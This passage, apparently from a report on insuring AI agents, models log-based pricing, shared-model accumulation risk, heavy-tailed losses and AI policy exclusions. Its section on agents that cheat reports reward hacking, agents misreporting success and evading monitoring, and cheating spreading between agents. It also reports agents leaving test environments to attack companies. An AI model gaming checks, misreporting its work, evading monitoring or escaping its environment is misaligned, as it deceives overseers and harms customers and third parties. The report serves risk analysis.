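| $50 | $0 | $0 | $1.35 | $1 |
| $51,000 | $1,000 | $27 | $1,377 | $40 |
| $200,000 | $150,000 | $4,050 | $5,400 | $40 |

Under the rule, only the $200,000 payment is checked. The retailer would want a check on the $51,000 payment too, because it would bear the first $50,000 of the loss. The rule minimises the insurer's claims plus the cost of reviews, and leaves out the customer's losses below the deductible. This matters less in Xu and colleagues' experiments, where the deductible is never above $2,000. But if a certificate for the refund agent used this rule to set which payments a clerk must check, it could remove checks that were well worth their cost.

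The rule also treats each run separately. One wrong $50 refund hardly matters, but the same misreading repeated for weeks could cost $500,000. A clerk who rejects the first such refund may prevent the rest, but the calculation for a single refund leaves out this benefit. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that losses that build up across sessions need a separate calculation. The retailer might do better to check a random sample of refunds every day, and all of them for a week or two after each change in the returns policy.

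### What the experiments found

Xu and colleagues first compared prices across five batches of 5,000 simulated runs. A flat price for the product differed from a run's expected loss by $17,700 on average, while a price based on the customer, task and activity log differed by $569.

The simulation made pricing from logs much easier than it would be in practice. As in the irreversibility test, it generated each log's risk scores by adding small random errors to the run's true chance of failure, so the log came close to giving that chance directly. The price for each run also depended on that run's own log, which doesn't exist when the customer buys the policy. Xu and colleagues suggest adjusting the premium as the run proceeds. A retailer that wanted a fixed price for the year would need a price based on earlier logs, and the $569 doesn't measure how accurate that price would be.

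They then used 1,000 real logs from SWE-smith, a collection of coding-agent runs, to compare ways of stepping in before a loss.

| Approach | Share of runs interrupted | Average loss in the worst 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Set accurate premiums only | 0% | About $11,000 |
| Step in at every deletion, database change or payment | 25.7% | $5,018 |
| Follow the advice of a panel of AI reviewers | 51.3% | About $3,100 |
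| Step in when the avoided claim exceeds the cost | 18.8% | $3,069 |

The 72% cut mentioned earlier came from the review rule, which reduced the worst losses about as much as the AI panel did, with far fewer interruptions. Accurate premiums alone didn't reduce those losses.

The logs are real, but fixed rules set the losses and how much of each loss a review was assumed to prevent. The review rule used those same estimates to choose which runs to interrupt, so it was bound to find the runs with high estimated losses. The dollar amounts came from scenarios, not from insurers' claims. Xu and colleagues checked the scenarios against 31 public incidents, including the Air Canada chatbot's C$812 mistake and a $2.3 billion cyberattack on a payments company. They say that the results can rank the approaches but can't supply actual insurance rates.

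A second expert checked the suggested labels on 300 of the logs and accepted 295 unchanged. The expert saw the suggested labels before judging them, which makes agreement more likely. In the reviewed audit, the explanation for the loss was rated fully convincing in only 53.7% of cases and partly convincing in the rest. The labels seem reasonable as descriptions of what went wrong, but the audit didn't test whether the dollar amounts were right.

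A more demanding test of whether the risk score could predict which runs had failed at their task used 5,000 SWE-smith logs. Given one failed run and one successful run, the method rated the failed one as riskier 63.7% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A neural network trained on the sequence of tools did so 67.6% of the time, but a claims adjuster would find its scores harder to explain.

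Even the 63.7% may overstate how well the score performs. Xu and colleagues also report 54.8% for the run's risk score alone, and attribute the higher figure to a calibration that fits only the two numbers in the S-shaped curve. That calibration changes the probabilities but either keeps the runs in the same order or exactly reverses it, so it can't explain the improvement.

In a small trial on customer-service tasks, the relationship was sometimes reversed. Agents that took few actions could fail because company policy had prevented them from acting. A customer who doesn't get a refund may be annoyed, but the retailer is unlikely to make a large claim. An insurer therefore couldn't apply the curve fitted to coding agents to the refund agent.

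Better information about each run also didn't keep the simulated insurers solvent. Under a pricing formula with no proper charge for very large losses, premiums covered claims and administration in at most 4.5% of simulated periods. The largest charge tested raised this to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought cover at the higher price. These figures exclude the insurer's capital and any reinsurance, so a real insurer would survive more often.

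### Why the agent needs a defined role

Xu and colleagues prove a theorem about when logs improve on a price based only on the product. With high probability, the reduction in squared pricing error is at least

Δ − *C* × *B*² × *R*² × √((*d* log *n* + log(1/*δ*)) / *n*).

Here Δ is the improvement that unlimited data would bring. It is zero if every run of the same product has the same expected claim. The second term is the penalty for learning from only *n* past runs. It grows with *B*, the largest possible claim, and with *d*, the number of log features that the pricing model uses. *R* is the upper limit on the size of those features, *C* is a constant and *δ* is the small chance that the guarantee fails. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of runs needed to guarantee an improvement is proportional to *B*⁴*R*⁴*d*/Δ².

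A defined role keeps *d* small because it limits what the agent can do and how many steps it can take. With five features per action and at most ten actions, *d* is 50. An agent with 50 features per action and up to 1,000 actions has a *d* of 50,000 and would need about 1,000 times as many runs, if nothing else changed. A spending cap helps by reducing *B*, but it also makes claims more alike, which lowers Δ and offsets some of the gain.

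A general-purpose agent has no fixed list of tasks or tools, so nothing in its contract limits *d*. Xu and colleagues accept that a statistician could still compress its logs into a manageable number of features, but they object that neither the customer nor a claims adjuster could then tell which activities the premium covered. This is a good reason to define the agent's role in the policy. The theorem gives conditions under which logs are sure to help, but logs may help outside those conditions too, so it doesn't prove that insurers can never price a general-purpose agent.

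Even when an agent has a defined role, the theorem's guarantee assumes that past and future runs are independent and come from the same process. A new foundation model breaks that assumption, and so does a fraudster who changes tactics after each failed attempt.

### Agents that cheat

Tests and logs are useful to an insurer only if the agent's good results are genuine. AI agents sometimes satisfy the scoring system through a shortcut without doing the job properly, which researchers call reward hacking. In December 2026, Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models, each averaged over 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another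 team was using, which a test that measured only free space would have counted as a success.

These percentages aren't claim rates, since most shortcuts would cost little and the scenarios may tempt agents more often than normal work does. But they show that an insurer can't rely on the developer's name. Gray Swan lists rates of 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, in reports dated six days apart. The insurer needs results for the exact model inside the agent, and new results when the vendor replaces that model.

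Cheating can also inflate the scores an insurer would use to set a price. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheats such as looking up published solutions. Stern instructions reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more in response to a prompt meant to stop them.

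Even a little cheating on tests can lead an insurer to charge far too little to cover an agent that seems reliable. Suppose the refund agent passes 99% of the simulated policy changes, but in 2% of all cases it passes only because it found the expected answer in the test files. It then actually misreads 3% of the changes instead of 1%, so the insurer's expected cost is $27,000 a year instead of $9,000.

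An insurer could search the logs for cheating, but it wouldn't find all of it. The UK government's AI Security Institute used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its own evaluations, and it treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus, over 475 runs each. Most of the models didn't admit to cheating when asked afterwards. In December 2026, the institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

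Agents also misreport their work outside tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of them and severe evasion of monitoring in about 2%, possibly with some overlap. One agent said it had converted a set of software tests when it had deleted one that it couldn't convert. Its log recorded the deletion, so an insurer should trust the record of actions over the agent's summary. Xu and colleagues' method relies on recorded actions, though it identifies them partly by keywords and can mistake coding work for financial work.

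Other agents can also change how an agent behaves. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the teammate's work had been accepted, 94% cheated, and 34% still did when an AI reviewer had rejected it. If the refund agent will share a work record with other agents, testing it alone could make it look much safer than it is.

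An honest system can also do well in tests and fail in use. Buckley's account of the panel includes the property company Zillow, whose house-pricing algorithm worked in testing but lost $300 million when conditions differed from its training data. The retailer could reduce this risk by giving the agent live refund requests for several months, including Christmas, while clerks continue to make the decisions. Someone independent of the vendor could then compare the agent's choices with the clerks' and investigate the differences. This would give the insurer a failure rate based on the retailer's own customers and policies before the agent sent any money.

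## What happens if many agents fail at once?

Running the refund agent alongside the clerks can show how often it would go wrong at one retailer, but not how many other retailers' agents would go wrong in the same week. Insurers use the term "accumulation risk" for the chance that one cause produces claims on many policies at once. This risk can make an agent very expensive to insure even if the agent rarely fails.

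### When pooling stops helping

Suppose an insurer sells *N* policies, each with the same expected yearly loss and variance σ². If the losses are independent, the variance of the average loss per policy is σ²/*N*. Quadrupling the number of policies halves the standard deviation of that average, so a large insurer can predict it closely and charge little more than the expected loss. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) prices independent cyber losses as the expected claim plus a margin that protects the insurer from ruin.

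Xu and colleagues show what happens when a shared shock can strike every policy. In most years claims are independent, but with probability *q* a year brings a shock, such as a faulty model update, that raises the average loss on all policies. As the insurer adds policies, the variance of its average loss approaches

*q*(1 − *q*) × (E[*Y*_shock] − E[*Y*_ordinary])².

The two expected values are the average loss per policy in a shock year and in an ordinary year. *N* doesn't appear in the formula, so selling more policies can't bring the variance down to zero.

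### A portfolio of 10,000 policies

Suppose the insurer covers the agents of 10,000 retailers, with a limit of $1 million per retailer. Each retailer has an independent 1% chance of a claim each year, and every claim is for the full $1 million. The insurer expects 100 claims a year, costing $100 million. The standard deviation is about ten claims, so annual losses should exceed about $126 million only once in 200 years. European regulation requires insurers to hold enough capital for a year that bad. Trout gives one year in 100 and one in 250 as other common benchmarks.

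Now suppose that all the agents run on one model, and that each year there is a 1% chance of a fault that affects 30% of customers. A year with the fault brings 3,000 claims from it and about 70 ordinary claims from the other customers. The expected annual loss rises by only about $30 million, to $130 million. But the fault occurs on average once in 100 years, and losses are worse than typical in half of those fault years, so the 1-in-200-year loss is the loss in a typical fault year, about $3.07 billion.

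The next table gives the standard deviation of the average loss per policy, assuming the fault gives each customer a 30% chance of a claim.

| Number of policies | Independent claims only | With the shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $9,950 | $31,500 |
| 10,000 | $995 | $29,600 |
| 1,000,000 | $99 | $29,600 |

Premiums cover the expected loss, but the insurer also needs capital to cover the rest of a 1-in-200-year loss, and it has to pay investors for that capital. Suppose they want 8% a year on top of what the insurer earns by keeping their money in safe assets. With independent claims, the insurer needs $26 million of capital, which costs about $2 million a year, and the premium before administrative costs is $10,200. With the shared fault, it needs $2.94 billion, which costs $235 million a year, and the premium is $36,500. The shared fault raises the expected loss by 30% but more than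 triples the premium. About $3,000 of the $26,300 increase pays for expected claims, and the rest pays for capital.

A rule based on the 1-in-200-year loss can also fail to account for the shared fault. If the chance of the fault were 0.4% a year instead of 1%, it would fall below the rule's 0.5% threshold, and the 1-in-200-year loss would be only about $131 million. The insurer could satisfy the rule and still go bankrupt the first time the fault occurred.

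Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, doesn't have this blind spot. It is the same measure as the CVaR in Xu and colleagues' premium formula. Two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove that for a large group of agents sharing a model, expected shortfall per agent approaches

*M* × *p* / (1 − *τ*) + *μ*.

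Here *p* is the chance of the shared fault, *M* is the extra loss it causes per agent, *μ* is the average loss without it, and *τ* is 0.95 if the measure covers the worst 5% of cases. The formula holds when *p* is no larger than 1 − *τ*. For the portfolio above, it gives a floor of $69,400 per policy, more than five times the expected loss. The floor would be the same with a million policies.

The model's inputs are hard to estimate. Nagaraj and Lee call their numbers illustrative and leave calibration as an open problem. According to *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), insurers have no loss data on AI catastrophes to fit such a model to, and can only borrow data from cloud outages, software supply-chain incidents and bad model releases. The estimated loss depends heavily on the inputs. If the fault hit 10% of customers instead of 30%, the 1-in-200-year loss would be $1.09 billion.

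### Very large losses without a shared cause

Pooling can also fail when losses are completely independent, if a single one can be larger than all the others together. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, review the mathematics of such heavy-tailed losses. In the simplest model, the Pareto distribution, the chance that a loss *X* exceeds some amount *x* is

P(*X* > *x*) = (*m* / *x*)^*α*,

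where *m* is the smallest possible loss and *α* measures how quickly large losses become rare. With *α* at 0.7, a loss ten times as large is only five times less likely. Each tenfold step up in size then adds twice as much to the average as the step before, and the sum never settles. Whenever *α* is 1 or less, the expected loss is infinite.

Diversification then increases the chance of a very large loss. One insurer could take on the whole of one such risk, and another a 10,000th share of each of 10,000 independent ones. With *α* at 0.7, the second insurer is about 16 times as likely to suffer a sufficiently large loss, because it has 10,000 chances of meeting a loss so large that even a small share is ruinous.

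Chen and Wang accept that no real loss has an infinite mean, since nobody can lose more money than exists, but they argue that infinite-mean models often fit the data better and that capping them can give varying or misleading results. The studies they collect estimate *α* at 0.6–0.7 for cyber losses and for nuclear accidents, and at about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta. The evidence isn't always strong. In a study of banks' operational losses, *α* was below 1 for six of eight business lines, but significantly so for only two. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) also found cyber losses of the infinite-mean type in a large commercial dataset, though a few extreme events probably drove many of its results.

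Nobody has enough claims to estimate *α* for AI agents. Trout and colleagues see signs that the tail is getting heavier, since the public cases have gone from an invented refund policy at Air Canada to lawsuits over deaths. These cases show that larger losses are possible, but we can't use them to estimate how quickly the probability of a loss falls with its size, because they are only the ones that made the news.

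Heavy tails and shared causes need different remedies. A $1 million limit on each claim solves the heavy-tail problem for the insurer, because no single claim can dwarf the rest. The customer or the victim bears any loss above the limit. But the limit doesn't prevent one cause from producing many claims at once. In the portfolio above, the insurer lost $3.07 billion even though no claim exceeded $1 million.

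#### What a clean record leaves out

An insurer with 10,000 policies and no shared failure in five years has 50,000 policy-years of experience, which is plenty for estimating ordinary claims, but only five yearly observations for estimating the risk of a fault that affects all the agents at once. A fault with a 1% yearly chance of causing such a failure has a 95% chance of causing none in five years. By the rule of three, the insurer would need about 300 years without a shared failure to be 95% confident that the yearly chance was below 1%, and vendors would have replaced the model long before then.

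A record with no claims is even less informative about heavy tails, because statisticians estimate *α* from the sizes of the largest losses, and it has none. Even a hundred claims might be too few. If *α* were 0.7 and the smallest possible claim were $10,000, there would be a 45% chance that none of the hundred exceeded $10 million.

Small claims can help estimate how often large ones will occur, if both arise in the same way. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used insurance claims from 2020–2024 to study cyber events that cost less than $1 billion, and estimated the size of each event from its number of victims. Each tenfold increase in size made an event five to seven times less likely, which corresponds to an *α* between 0.70 and 0.85. This pattern was consistent with 24 larger catastrophes from the past 30 years. By extrapolation,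 an event costing $100–250 billion should happen about every 206 years.

That event would be 100 times the largest of 2020–2024, so the largest must have cost $1–2.5 billion. Yet in July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, and Trout and colleagues estimate the losses in the United States alone at tens of billions of dollars. Henderson and colleagues must have left out that outage or valued it far lower, and including it at the higher figure would probably make very large events look more frequent. Extrapolating the frequency of mass failures from small AI claims would be riskier still, because a refund sent to the wrong person has different causes from a fault in every copy of a model.

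### How agents could fail together

A model provider can change thousands of agents in a day. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then reversed the update a week later because many users found the model sycophantic. After a similar update, refund agents at every retailer using the model might start believing every customer's story. In the CrowdStrike outage, which didn't involve AI, one supplier similarly sent one fault to many customers. The effects of that outage were obvious at once, whereas agents could go on overpaying refunds for weeks.

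An attacker who finds a message that fools one copy of a model can send it to every other copy. Trout and colleagues list jailbreaks that work on many models, hidden instructions that spread from agent to agent, and flaws in the common protocols that connect agents to tools. Researchers found a vulnerability that affected every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform and could have exposed customers' data. So far such attacks have been demonstrations, and none has caused a major loss. Vendors also rebuild much of their software every few months, which gives an unnoticed flaw less time to do damage.

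Nagaraj and Lee argue that a model's popularity attracts attackers. If an attack costs the same to develop no matter how many companies use the model, but the attacker's potential gain grows with each company, the most widely used model is the best target. The retailer's agent could become riskier because competitors had adopted the same model, even if the agent itself had not changed.

A supplier can also go offline. Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide roughly 60% of the cloud computing that AI agents run on. For a retailer, an outage mostly means late refunds. The cost might be modest if clerks can take over, but a retailer that has dismissed its clerks has no one to do the work.

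Courts can also cause losses on many policies at once. A single ruling that makes companies liable for a new kind of AI mistake would raise the cost of claims on every policy that covers such mistakes. Unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring the American liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s.

#### Agents that react to each other

Agents can spread a failure even if they run on different models. In early 2023, users coaxed Microsoft's Bing chatbot into playing an evil character and posted the results online. The chatbot then retrieved those posts in later conversations, which made the character easier to bring out. Similarly, customers' shopping agents might discover wording that wins refunds and share it with one another.

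Nagaraj and Lee adapt a model of epidemics to this kind of contagion. Suppose each agent has links to *c* others on average, and a compromised agent passes the problem along each link with probability *r*. The spread depends on *β* = *c* × *r*. If *β* is below 1, the outbreak dies out after a few agents. If it is above 1, the outbreak may reach a share *S* of all the agents, where *S* solves

*S* = 1 − e^(−*βS*).

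In a network of 10,000 agents with ten links each, if *r* is 8%, *β* is 0.8 and the average outbreak reaches about five agents. If *r* is 12%, *β* is 1.2, and a single compromised agent has a 31% chance of starting an outbreak that reaches about 3,100 agents. Small improvements in security can therefore have a much larger effect near the threshold than elsewhere. Dividing the agents into ten isolated groups would limit the worst outbreak to about 310 agents.

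The model assumes that links between agents are random, but real agents cluster around a few suppliers and platforms. No insurer has measured *c* or *r*, and Trout and colleagues doubt that more than fifty people worldwide work full-time on studying failures among interacting agents.

### Would different models fail separately?

An insurer could reduce the shared loss by spreading its customers across several models. The table below assumes that each model has an independent 1% chance of a fault that affects 30% of its users.

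| Models, with equal numbers of customers | Expected loss | 1-in-200-year loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | $130 million | $3.07 billion |
| Three | $130 million | about $1.1 billion |
| Ten | $130 million | about $0.4 billion |

Trout and colleagues report that three providers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, account for over 80% of deployments. Elsewhere they call the same figure a market share, which might not match the share of agents exactly. Either way, a large insurer would struggle to avoid having thousands of customers who use the same provider.

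They also give two reasons a failure at one provider might not reach all its customers. Each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways, and most developers of AI applications keep a backup model from another provider. A backup is a good defence against an outage, but it helps much less if the main model keeps running and gives wrong answers, because nothing triggers the switch.

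The backup may also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one set of test questions, models agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong. Models from the same company shared more errors, but more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If that pattern persists, independent backups will become harder to find as models improve.

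*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even stronger relationship, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. These correlations probably overstate the models' shared weakness. The study measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, so an event that nobody could have foreseen gives every forecaster a large error in the same direction. Good human forecasters would have correlated errors for the same reason.

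Copies of one model are more alike still. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents on the same model had an average error correlation of 0.68. The number of independent forecasters with the same combined accuracy is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*),

which gives 1.4 for *n* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.68. Even an unlimited number of copies would be worth only about 1.5 independent forecasters.

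In all of these experiments, every model answered the same questions. Refund agents usually see different complaints on different days, so their everyday mistakes should be much less correlated than the models' mistakes were. The experiments are a better guide to days when every agent faces the same problem, such as a new fraud that works on all of them. Spreading customers across providers should still reduce the 1-in-200-year loss, but by less than the table shows.

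### Who can carry the shared loss?

Reinsurers can bear a shared loss more cheaply than a specialist AI insurer because they also cover hurricanes and earthquakes. A model fault and a major hurricane are unlikely to happen in the same year, so the same capital can cover both. But a reinsurer takes on risks from many insurers, and if their customers all depend on the same three providers, the AI losses will arrive together. Reinsurers can estimate storm damage from measures such as wind speed, but *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* points out that a model failure has no obvious equivalent.

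Catastrophe bonds can bring in money from other investors. An insurer sells the bond and keeps the proceeds in a trust. Investors receive high interest, but if a specified disaster happens, they lose some or all of their money, which the insurer uses to pay claims. Because investors put up the full amount in advance, this form of cover is expensive, and it provides only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover.

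For AI, nobody has agreed on an event that should trigger payment. A bond that paid whenever a provider was offline for 12 hours might pay after an outage that cost retailers little, and pay nothing after three weeks of unnoticed overpayments. Some people hope to learn from the price of such bonds how likely investors think an AI disaster is. Trout and colleagues doubt this would work, because AI developers know far more about their systems than investors do, and somebody would still have to assess the risk before selling the bond.

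Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to provide limited cover for catastrophes that cause losses below about $50 billion, such as another CrowdStrike outage, and virtually none for larger ones. The 11 September attacks, which they put at roughly $150 billion in today's dollars, and the COVID-19 pandemic both lie above this threshold, as would a terrorist attack with a weapon designed by AI. The threshold is a judgment about how much capital insurers can raise. Cyber insurers worldwide collected nearly $15 billion in premiums last year, according to a Munich Re estimate quoted by Carrier Management, so a $50 billion loss that fell entirely on them would exceed three years of premiums. But Henderson and colleagues describe their $100–250 billion cyber event as "not extraordinary relative to other insurance lines", so the private limit may be higher.

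Only governments have enough money to cover losses above the limit. American nuclear power has three layers of cover. Insurers pay the first $500 million or so, the industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government pays the rest. After the 2001 attacks, insurers excluded terrorism from their policies, and airlines and builders could no longer meet the insurance requirements in their loans. Flights and construction projects stopped until the government stepped in. It later created a federal backstop for terrorism losses. The backstop is a straight subsidy, and there is evidence that it has made policyholders less careful. The nuclear scheme has brought the government a modest profit, and it gives plant owners a reason to watch each other because the industry shares the cost of an accident.

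None of these arrangements makes the shared fault less likely. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only prevention can do that, mainly by limiting dependence on any one model. Their result for irreversible harm assumes that a reviewer can't stop the action in time, as when someone reads the logs the next morning. But a clerk who approves refunds before they go out can stop them. A retailer could bring the clerks back for a week or two after each model update and otherwise leave the agent unsupervised. This would help with faults that show up quickly, but not with an attack that comes months later.

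### Leaving the shared loss out of the policy

Insurers mostly control accumulation by excluding it or keeping limits low. Trout and colleagues say limits are usually in the tens of millions of dollars and policies may exclude large outages at model providers. In August, Carrier Management reported that parts of the industry were discussing exclusions for events in which one AI model or platform causes losses at many organisations. None of the 26 products and exclusions in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* covers accumulation across many policyholders.

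An insurer can also offer a sublimit, a lower maximum for one kind of loss. The table applies the three approaches to the 10,000 policies, using the same 8% cost of capital.

| Terms for the shared fault | 1-in-200-year loss to the insurer | Premium | Left with customers after the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cover up to $1 million | $3.07 billion | $36,500 | Nothing |
| Sublimit of $100,000 | $0.40 billion | $12,600 | $2.7 billion |
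| Excluded | $0.13 billion | $10,200 | $3.0 billion |

The exclusion makes the policy cheap, and a small insurer may be unable to sell one without it. Trout and colleagues recommend it for shared losses that nobody can yet insure. But it is hard to apply. If the refund agent starts overpaying after an update, the insurer will want to blame the model and the retailer its own instructions, which the policy covers. Without detailed logs, neither can prove its case.

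The exclusion also removes the insurer's reason to study the shared fault. The insurer would charge $10,200 whether the chance of the fault was 0.1% a year or 10%, because it pays nothing either way. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* calls an exclusion "a market response, not an insurability finding". Like the caps on nuclear cover, the exclusion isn't evidence of danger. The insurer's decision to cover the agent's other mistakes also doesn't show whether the model might fail everywhere at once. A certificate based on that policy would have to list shared model failures as a risk the insurer had not assessed.

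## What cover can a company buy for an agent that acts alone?

In December 2026, a company that wants to insure an AI agent can rely on ordinary business policies that don't mention AI, or buy one of a few policies written for AI, with limits of up to $50 million. But insurers are adding AI exclusions to ordinary policies, and sellers of the specialist policies rarely publish the full wording. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether an insurer has knowingly agreed to cover an agent that acts without human approval.

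### Policies that don't mention AI

Cover is "silent" when a policy neither names AI losses nor excludes them. Trout and colleagues estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent as of March 2026. Most of it sits in four kinds of policy:

- Cyber insurance covers hacking and data breaches.
- Commercial general liability insurance covers injuries to other people and damage to their property.
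- Technology errors and omissions (E&O) insurance covers failures in a technology company's products or services.
- Directors and officers (D&O) insurance covers lawsuits against a company's managers.

The 90% figure comes from a fact sheet by the insurance broker Aon, which employs three of the report's co-authors. It can only be a rough estimate, because insurers that don't ask customers about AI can't add up their exposure to it. But public records also suggest that silence is common. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) describes a September study by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organisation RAND. They read insurers' filings with American state regulators and found that most of the market had not declared a position on AI. Romanosky also co-wrote the report by Trout and colleagues, so the two sources aren't fully independent.

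An insurance policy that doesn't mention AI may still pay for a loss caused by an agent. If the retailer's refund agent sent one customer's details to another, a cyber insurer might well treat it as a data breach. The retailer would have a weaker claim if the agent misread the returns policy and overpaid thousands of people. Most cyber policies are designed for security events such as unauthorised access, as Carrier Management explains, and the refund agent would have used only the access the retailer gave it.

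Insurers have so far recognised few claims as AI claims. In October, John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, described "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). But the insurer Allianz Commercial warns that confirmed AI claims understate the true exposure because other losses are hidden in cyber, directors' and officers', and liability policies (Rosanes, 2026, *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns*). If a claims adjuster records an agent's mistake as an ordinary software error, nobody will count it as an AI loss.

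### What the exclusions remove

Most American general liability insurers base their policies on standard forms drafted by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026, ISO introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) gives Verisk's summary of three of them. The table also includes a broader exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley, as described by the newsletter P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence.

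| Form | Type of insurance | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| ISO CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| ISO CG 40 48 | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| ISO CG 35 08 | Liability for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI |
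| W. R. Berkley PC 51380 | D&O, E&O and fiduciary liability | Any claim arising from the use, deployment or development of AI by any person or entity |

The ISO forms would hardly affect the refund agent's main risk, which is overpaying customers. Overpayments don't hurt anyone or damage anything, so general liability insurance wouldn't have covered them anyway. The forms would matter if the agent wrongly told a delivery company that a customer was a thief, because the insurance's cover for "personal and advertising injury" includes defamation.

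ISO defines generative AI as a machine-based system trained on data with "the ability to create content or responses", according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. An agent built on a language model fits that definition. Trout and colleagues point out that the definition treats a program that drafts text the same as an agent that makes plans and acts on them, although their risks differ. The exclusion also applies to a defamatory message whether or not a clerk approved it, so an insurer that adopts the exclusion hasn't made a judgment about unsupervised operation.

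The phrase "arising out of" could make the ISO exclusion broad. The broker Gallagher warns, in *What construction companies should know*, that the exclusion may apply even if AI was only one contributing factor, or if a vendor used it. Suppose a contractor used an AI tool to calculate how much weight the retailer's shelves could bear, and a shelf fell on a shopper. The retailer's insurer might refuse to pay. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, thinks the new exclusions could lead to a new generation of coverage disputes.

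Some insurers use even broader wording. *Policyholder Playbook*, by the law firm Haynes Boone, quotes a policy that excludes claims "in any way involving any actual or alleged use" of generative AI by the policyholder. W. R. Berkley's exclusion also applies to other kinds of AI and to use by other parties. If shareholders sued the retailer's directors over losses caused by a supplier's AI system, that exclusion could apply even if the retailer used no AI itself.

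#### How far they have spread

The best available count of generative AI exclusions comes from Trades Coverage, which sells insurance. Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that by 31 July the company had found 4,078 state-level records, of which 2,369 were in force. There had been none in mid-2025. The records cover 49 states and the District of Columbia.

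The count doesn't show how many companies have lost cover. The exclusions come from a set of six ISO forms, and if each record represents one form filed by one insurer in one state, an insurer that filed all six in all 50 states would account for 300 records. As few as 14 insurers could have produced the total. An insurer can also file an exclusion and not use it, as Erin Kenneally, who runs a startup that supplies underwriters with evidence about AI risk, points out in Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*. She also says that many companies have lost cover without knowing it.

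Regulators had approved over 80% of the AI exclusion forms that insurers had filed, according to Trout and colleagues. AIG, Great American, Hamilton and Philadelphia have filed their own exclusions. Insurance Business reports that the broker Willis found a shift in professional liability insurance between January 2025 and January 2026, from policies that didn't mention AI to policies with either explicit cover or absolute exclusions. This change was faster than RAND's finding suggests, but Willis was describing only one kind of insurance.

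### Cyber insurers after the 2026 incidents

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had left controlled test environments and carried out cyberattacks on companies without direct human instruction. The attacks caused no reported damage. Carrier Management reported that insurers mostly responded by clarifying how existing policy wording applied to AI instead of excluding AI.

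QBE said its cyber policies still cover losses when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. It called AI "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk". Beazley said companies want broad cyber policies to include AI risks, and that it was developing new cover. In October, Marsh argued against broad AI exclusions, partly because AI is becoming hard to separate from the other causes of a loss. As a broker, Marsh has an interest in keeping cover available, but its argument fits the example of the contractor's shelf.

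QBE's position should help the victim of a runaway agent, since to the victim the attack looks much like any other hack. The situation is more difficult for a company whose own agent causes the loss. Carrier Management gives the example of an agent that is allowed to fix security flaws but instead exploits one and exposes sensitive data. Such a case may involve no outside attacker and, at the start, no unauthorised access. Jenny Soubra of Verisk said some insurers were discussing exclusions for costly decisions by an agent acting as designed, and might not classify those decisions as cyber events. Many of the refund agent's mistakes would be decisions of this kind.

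Even a cyber insurer that agreed to cover those mistakes might require the wrong safeguards. Kenneally reviewed 357 publicly reported AI incidents and judged that no standard cyber control would have helped in 329 of them (92%), and that the controls would have helped only partly in the other 28. She did the classification herself, and her company would benefit if insurers wanted other kinds of evidence. But her reasoning holds for the refund agent, because a login check can confirm that the agent is allowed to use the payment system but not that a customer is owed a refund.

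### Policies written for AI

Insurers sell affirmative cover, which explicitly names AI losses, as an addition to an existing policy or as a separate policy. Additions to cyber policies often have a sublimit for AI losses. The main products relevant to agents are below, with details from *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, which relied on public descriptions.

| Product | What it covers | Limit | Other public details |
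|---|---|---|---|
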